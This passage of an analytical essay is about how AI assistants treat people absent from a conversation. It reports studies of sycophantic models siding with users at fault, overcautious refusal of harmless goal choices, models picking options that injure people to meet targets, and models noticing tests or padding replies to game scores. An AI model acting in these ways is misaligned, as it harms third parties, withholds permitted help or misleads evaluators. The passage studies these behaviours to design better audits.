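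False alarms are a bigger problem for a chatbot company than for a therapist because the company has so many more users. Suppose a service has 500 million users and 500 of them are planning serious violence. Its automated system flags 90% of those 500 and one in 10,000 of everyone else. That makes 450 real cases and about 50,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged users are dangerous. If human reviewers then clear 99% of the false cases and keep 90% of the real ones, the police will hear about 405 dangerous people and about 500 harmless ones.

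These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the reviewers. It might be reasonable to accept five hundred mistaken reports to prevent even a few killings. Fifty thousand would be much harder to defend, because a police visit can be frightening or even dangerous for someone in a crisis, and the police could not investigate them all properly. People with violent thoughts might also stop mentioning them to an assistant that could have encouraged them to get help. O'Leary promises transparency about OpenAI's reports to the police. The most useful figures would be how many users it reports and how many of those reports are mistaken.

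A legal duty could also backfire. Fortune (2026) warns that companies might monitor less to avoid knowledge that would make them liable. Lior thinks courts would probably reject such wilful blindness. A law could also require a minimum level of monitoring. The case for a duty to act is strongest when a company's reviewers have concluded that a threat is credible, because by then the company has already intruded on the user's privacy and keeping quiet would not protect anyone else.

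If a user threatens someone, an assistant shouldn't contact the police or the threatened person on its own initiative. It can't reliably tell a real plan from fiction, and anyone could type threats in a neighbour's name to get the police sent to the neighbour's home. The assistant should refuse to help with violence, try to calm the user and suggest where to find support. Human reviewers should decide whether to alert anyone.

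Those reviewers should also consider warning the person in danger. OpenAI says it may contact "others who are best positioned to help", but when a user threatens someone else, it specifically commits only to notifying the police. In the *Tarasoff* case, the police knew about Poddar and let him go, and nobody warned Tatiana, who could have stayed away from him.

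## Testing whether an assistant takes absent people into account

A manager's view of whether the assistant's message was useful doesn't show how it affected Dana, who received it. Most tests of assistants rely on the user's view or an answer key, so they don't measure that effect. The closest existing evidence comes from research on social sycophancy, because an assistant that too readily affirms a user in a conflict can harm the other person.

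### When an assistant takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven with downloadable weights. Some prompts were 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. Other prompts described harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. When the models took a clear position on these, they endorsed the action 47% of the time.

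The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, since people affirmed none of the Reddit posters and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Outside the Reddit posts, the figures also exclude replies that took no explicit position. The median model took an explicit position on only 885 of 3,027 ordinary requests for advice.

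The researchers then tested how such replies affect their readers. The October 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title, reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, and the journal version added a third. In two of the three, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes. They read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour, then wrote a message to the other person. In the other, a live experiment, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real past conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

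The table shows how far the ratings of participants who received affirmation differed from those of participants who received criticism, on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
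| Real past dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The messages come closest to showing what an absent person would have received. In them, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation. The affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective. The other person in such a dispute therefore seems less likely to get an apology if the assistant takes the user's side.

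It is less certain whether that person would be worse off, because nobody asked them. The experiments measured what participants believed and intended, so they don't show who later apologised or whether an apology helped. In the live experiment, no forum had judged who was at fault, so a chatbot instructed to treat participants' behaviour as "morally unacceptable" may have pushed some blameless people towards apologising.

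The experiments also had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from affirmation and how much from criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one. In one study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant didn't make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that criticism may have caused much of the difference in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, though the two results don't directly contradict each other, because the earlier one was about willingness to apologise rather than blame.

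The main studies by Ibrahim and colleagues concern another group of absent people, the user's friends and relatives. Over three weeks, people who discussed personal matters with the sycophantic assistant became slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They didn't spend less time with others. In a separate experiment, users who had just talked to the sycophantic assistant felt less need to discuss the problem with someone close to them. In a dispute, the other party could lose an ally as a result, because a friend might have told the user that the user had been unfair. The effects were small, and once again only the users answered questions.

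User ratings are a poor test of how absent people fare, because users in these studies tended to prefer affirming or sycophantic replies. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three assistants, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one rather than the neutral or challenging one.

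### Telling the same story from both sides

A model may side with a Reddit poster simply because its moral standards differ from the forum's. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, designed a test that doesn't depend on whose standards are right. They took 1,591 disputes in which the forum had judged the poster not at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other party's point of view. They then gave the model under test each version separately and had it answer only whether the narrator was at fault.

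Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, give the example of a 15-year-old who asks whether it was wrong to get angry at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In the flipped version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out. A model could reasonably side with either of them, but if it tells each of them that they did nothing wrong, its verdict depends on who is telling the story.

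Let $a_i$ be 1 if the model clears the original narrator of dispute $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b_i$ be the same for the flipped version. With $n$ disputes, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i b_i$$

which is the share of disputes in which the model clears both narrators. The average across the same 11 models was 48%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did best at 15%, GPT-5 scored 22%, and a small Llama model scored 68%.

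Consistent verdicts don't guarantee even-handed replies. When GPT-5 could answer freely, it accepted the framing of both narrators in 81% of disputes. This matters for everyday requests because the manager asks for a draft, not a verdict on who is right.

A model could find both narrators blameless because it tends to flatter the user or because it accepts whatever account it is given. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user no longer appeared to be one of the parties. GPT-4o's score fell only from 40% to 35%, and a larger Llama model's score stayed at about 68%. Much of the problem may therefore come from accepting a one-sided account. If so, an assistant that stopped flattering the manager could still treat Dana unfairly.

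The test has weaknesses. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a short student project, found that 52% of the flipped posts had lost important details. If a rewrite leaves out what the narrator did wrong, it may be reasonable for a model to clear both narrators. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but it remained substantial. The forced choice also prevents a model from answering that nobody was at fault.

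In spring 2026, Klem and Peters ran the test on four newer models with 1,000 of the disputes, using both the developer interface (API) and the public chat websites.

| Model | Cleared both narrators, developer interface | Cleared both narrators, public website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

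Three of the four models were much more likely to agree with both sides when used on their public websites. Klem and Peters couldn't tell which feature of the websites caused this, but companies often add instructions there that make a chatbot warmer. DeepSeek's model was less likely to agree with both sides on its website, so no single correction can convert one set of results into the other, and developers have to test the product people use.

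Klem and Peters also checked the AI judge that scores the benchmark's other measures, such as whether a reply accepts the user's framing. In a sample of 100 replies, the judge marked 53% as accepting it, while two human raters marked 31% and 36%. Cheng and colleagues had reported much better agreement between the judge and their own raters. The verdict test avoids this problem because it doesn't need a judge.

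### Choosing between a goal and people's safety

In these disputes, the conversation reveals a conflict between the user and another person. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) instead tests situations in which harming people helps a model achieve its assigned goal. Each example makes the model a manager with a target, such as a higher crop yield. The model must choose between an option that meets the target but harms people, for instance by causing minor injuries to farm workers, and a safe option that misses the target.

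A model could score well by always choosing the cautious option, so the benchmark has a control set in which the only harm is to cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, and the sensible choice is to meet the target. The researchers also repeated the main test with an added instruction that only the goal mattered.

| Model | Avoided harming people | Met the target when only objects were at risk | Avoided harming people after the added instruction |
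|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 87% | 44% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 9% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did very well in the first column, but the second column shows that it protected furniture almost as firmly as people. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best balance, but one sentence removed nearly all its concern for people. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

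The benchmark also comes close to testing whether models weigh stakes. When Simhi and colleagues raised the share of people harmed from 5% to 15%, every model chose the harmful option less often. When they raised the benefit from 10% to 50%, GPT-4o, Gemini and two Qwen models chose the harmful option more often, while GPT-5 and Claude hardly changed. An assistant that weighed stakes proportionally would respond to both changes.

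To find out why models chose harm, the researchers asked them to rate which option was more harmful to people. A rating of 1 meant that the option serving the goal was much more harmful, and 4 was neutral. Human raters averaged 2.1, and the models averaged between 1.1 and 3.0. The smallest Qwen model rated the difference in harm as largest, yet it avoided the harmful option only 7% of the time. Claude rated the difference as smallest and avoided the harmful option most often. Simhi and colleagues conclude that the models recognise harm but give it too low a priority.

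That conclusion is convincing for ManagerBench but doesn't apply to people the prompt never mentions. ManagerBench's options describe the harm, so a model only has to read them. In the rota case, the manager doesn't say that anyone will be hurt, so an assistant with excellent priorities could still overlook the note. In earlier experiments, models named more affected people once they were told to list them, which suggests that failing to notice people is a separate problem from having poor priorities.

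*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) uses a design that could help separate the two problems. One version of its multi-step tasks gives the model the relevant facts and states the harm, while another gives only the facts, so the model has to infer the harm. If a model does worse in the second version, poor inference explains part of the failure. The second version is still easier than the manager's request, which also leaves out the facts about Dana's father.

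### How a full audit would work

An audit of how an assistant treats absent people would combine parts of these tests and use ordinary requests. The auditors would start with situations where they already know who is affected, ideally real cases in which they have interviewed everyone involved. In the night shift case, suppose the auditors know that Dana's father can't be alone after dark and that nobody else can stay with him before the end of the month. The assistant sees only the manager's request and the rota.

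The auditors then write several versions of the request that differ in a single clue:

1. The manager mentions that Dana's father can't be alone at night.
2. The rota has the original note, "Dana leaves at 5 for her dad".
3. The note reads only "Dana leaves at 5".
4. There is no note.

The auditors run each version many times, because replies vary. The version at which the assistant stops asking about clashes shows how strong a clue it needs. If it mentions a father in either of the last two versions, it is inventing him. A general question about clashes would still be reasonable in those versions, since most people who work shifts have other commitments.

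The manager's own remarks need similar treatment. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses templates that add one sentence to a dilemma, such as a claim that the narrator's friends all agree with the narrator, without changing the events. The auditors could add "everyone here thinks Dana will be fine with it". The remark gives no information about her father, so the assistant should be as willing to ask about clashes as it was without it.

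Another set of versions would change the stakes but keep the same clues. The move could last one night or a year, and the manager could have a spare worker for Monday or none. An assistant that always recommends two weeks' notice would do well on the original request but fail on these versions.

The auditors would also swap the two sides. In a new conversation, Dana shows the assistant her manager's message and asks for help with a reply. The assistant should write a different draft for her but make the same judgments in both conversations. If it tells the manager that three days' notice is reasonable and tells Dana that it is unacceptable, its judgment depends on who is asking. To avoid the lost details that Wang found, the auditors should write both requests from the same file and check that each contains the relevant facts.

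Finally, people in the recipient's position would read the results. For this case, the auditors could recruit shift workers who look after a relative and show them only the message that Dana would receive. The auditors would ask them when the new shifts start, what they would do if they couldn't manage them, and how the change would affect them. The factual questions matter because a gentle message can leave its reader unsure what is happening. Managers would separately judge whether the message achieves its purpose, since the workers might prefer one that doesn't change anyone's shifts.

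These ratings would cost more than an AI judge, but the disagreement Klem and Peters found shows why they are worth having. The raters' circumstances may still differ from Dana's. A carer with a helpful brother, for example, might not mind a change that would be very hard on her. Using several raters per message would show how much reactions vary, and the auditors could compare the ratings with what the real people said in the interviews.

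### Four kinds of failure

If the assistant writes the message without asking about clashes or mentioning notice, the reply alone doesn't show what went wrong. To find out, the auditors can rerun the request, adding one hint at a time. First they add that the change will also affect Dana's father. If the reply is still poor, they add that he can't be alone at night. If it is still poor after that, they add that two weeks' notice would help the family more than a Monday start would help the business. The first hint that leads to a good reply shows what the assistant failed to work out on its own.

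The invented results below come from 200 requests in which a careful assistant would have done something for an absent person.

| Result | Assistant P | Assistant Q |
|---|---|---|
| Good reply without help | 100 | 100 |
| Failure to notice: naming the person is enough | 60 | 10 |
| Failure to understand: the assistant needs to know how the person is affected | 20 | 15 |
| Failure to weigh: the assistant needs to know whose stake is larger | 12 | 55 |
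| Failure to act: no added information is enough | 8 | 20 |

Both assistants succeed half the time but need different fixes. P usually fails because it overlooks people, so its developer should train it to look for them. That training would do little for Q, which usually finds the right people but gives their interests too little weight. ManagerBench would detect Q's main problem but could miss P's entirely.

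The last row needs careful interpretation, because an assistant might write the plain message out of respect for the manager's authority. The auditors can ask the assistant separately which option is better overall. If it favours giving notice but doesn't mention that option to the manager, it has failed to act on its own judgment.

To test for failures to understand, the auditors can also score the assistant's explanation of the harm. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that handle images as well as text, gives more credit for explaining how the harm comes about and what it leads to than for identifying the affected person. An answer that names the bicycle instead of its owner as the victim earns no credit for identifying the person. In the night-shift case, "Dana's father may be affected" would earn a little credit, and "he may be alone overnight from Monday" would earn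 much more.

Adding help may also reveal what the auditors want. An assistant might improve its reply after they mention Dana's father simply because they thought he was worth mentioning. To check for this, they can name someone who isn't affected, such as a sister of Dana's who lives abroad. If the draft changes just as much, the assistant is responding to the mention rather than to anyone's interests.

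The auditors should use stake-weighted recall and report the results separately for each kind of absent party. This takes a large sample. With 200 requests and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. If only 40 of the requests involve dependants, the margin for that group is about 15 points, which could hide a serious weakness. The results on failures to notice absent parties could also inform the corrections for missing people described earlier.

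### Scoring well without helping anyone

Suppose an assistant ends every reply with "Remember to consider how this may affect Dana and her family", but the message it writes for the manager to send Dana is the same as before. It would get full marks on a test that counted mentions of other people. Developers could cause this without intending to if they trained a model to do well on such a test, because adding a sentence would be the easiest way for it to improve its score.

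Studies of sycophancy have a similar difficulty. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, argue that a reply must have moved towards the user's view and become less sound as a result to count as sycophantic, so warmth or agreement alone isn't enough. Likewise, an audit should count concern for Dana only if it changes something that matters to her. The simplest check is to compare the drafts written with and without the clue about her father. If only the note to the manager differs, the assistant has left the decision to the manager, and the auditors need to know how often managers act on such notes.

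A model can get a perfect score on the two-sided test without giving useful verdicts. Cheng and colleagues retrained a small Llama model to be less sycophantic, and two of the resulting versions never cleared both narrators, but these versions gave no verdict on most of the prompts. A model that told every narrator they were at fault would also score 0%, although it would be just as inconsistent as one that cleared everybody. Auditors should therefore also report how often a model blames both sides and how often it gives no verdict.

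Instructions can also make a model behave the same way in almost every case. When Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating or less indirect "when it is appropriate to do so", the models tended to change either nearly all their replies or hardly any. An assistant told to consider absent people might similarly add a question about clashes to every message, including an invitation to a birthday lunch. The audit therefore needs its own version of ManagerBench's control set, with requests that affect nobody else or affect others too little to mention. An assistant should lose marks for raising concerns about these requests.

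The assistant should also lose marks for helping absent people at the user's expense without saying so. If it quietly changed Monday to a date two weeks later, the shift workers would probably rate the message highly. The managers' ratings would reveal the change if the auditors asked them to check the facts as well as the tone.

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Simhi and colleagues found that some replies to ManagerBench showed awareness of being tested, and they warn that training on their examples could produce high scores and a false sense of security. Audit requests should therefore look like ordinary work, with typing errors, irrelevant attachments and no hint of a moral dilemma. Auditors should keep some requests secret and replace them regularly. They can also compare the results with a sample of real conversations, if users agree to share them. If an assistant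 asks about clashes in 80% of test requests but only 20% of similar real ones, the 20% figure better indicates how it treats people like Dana.
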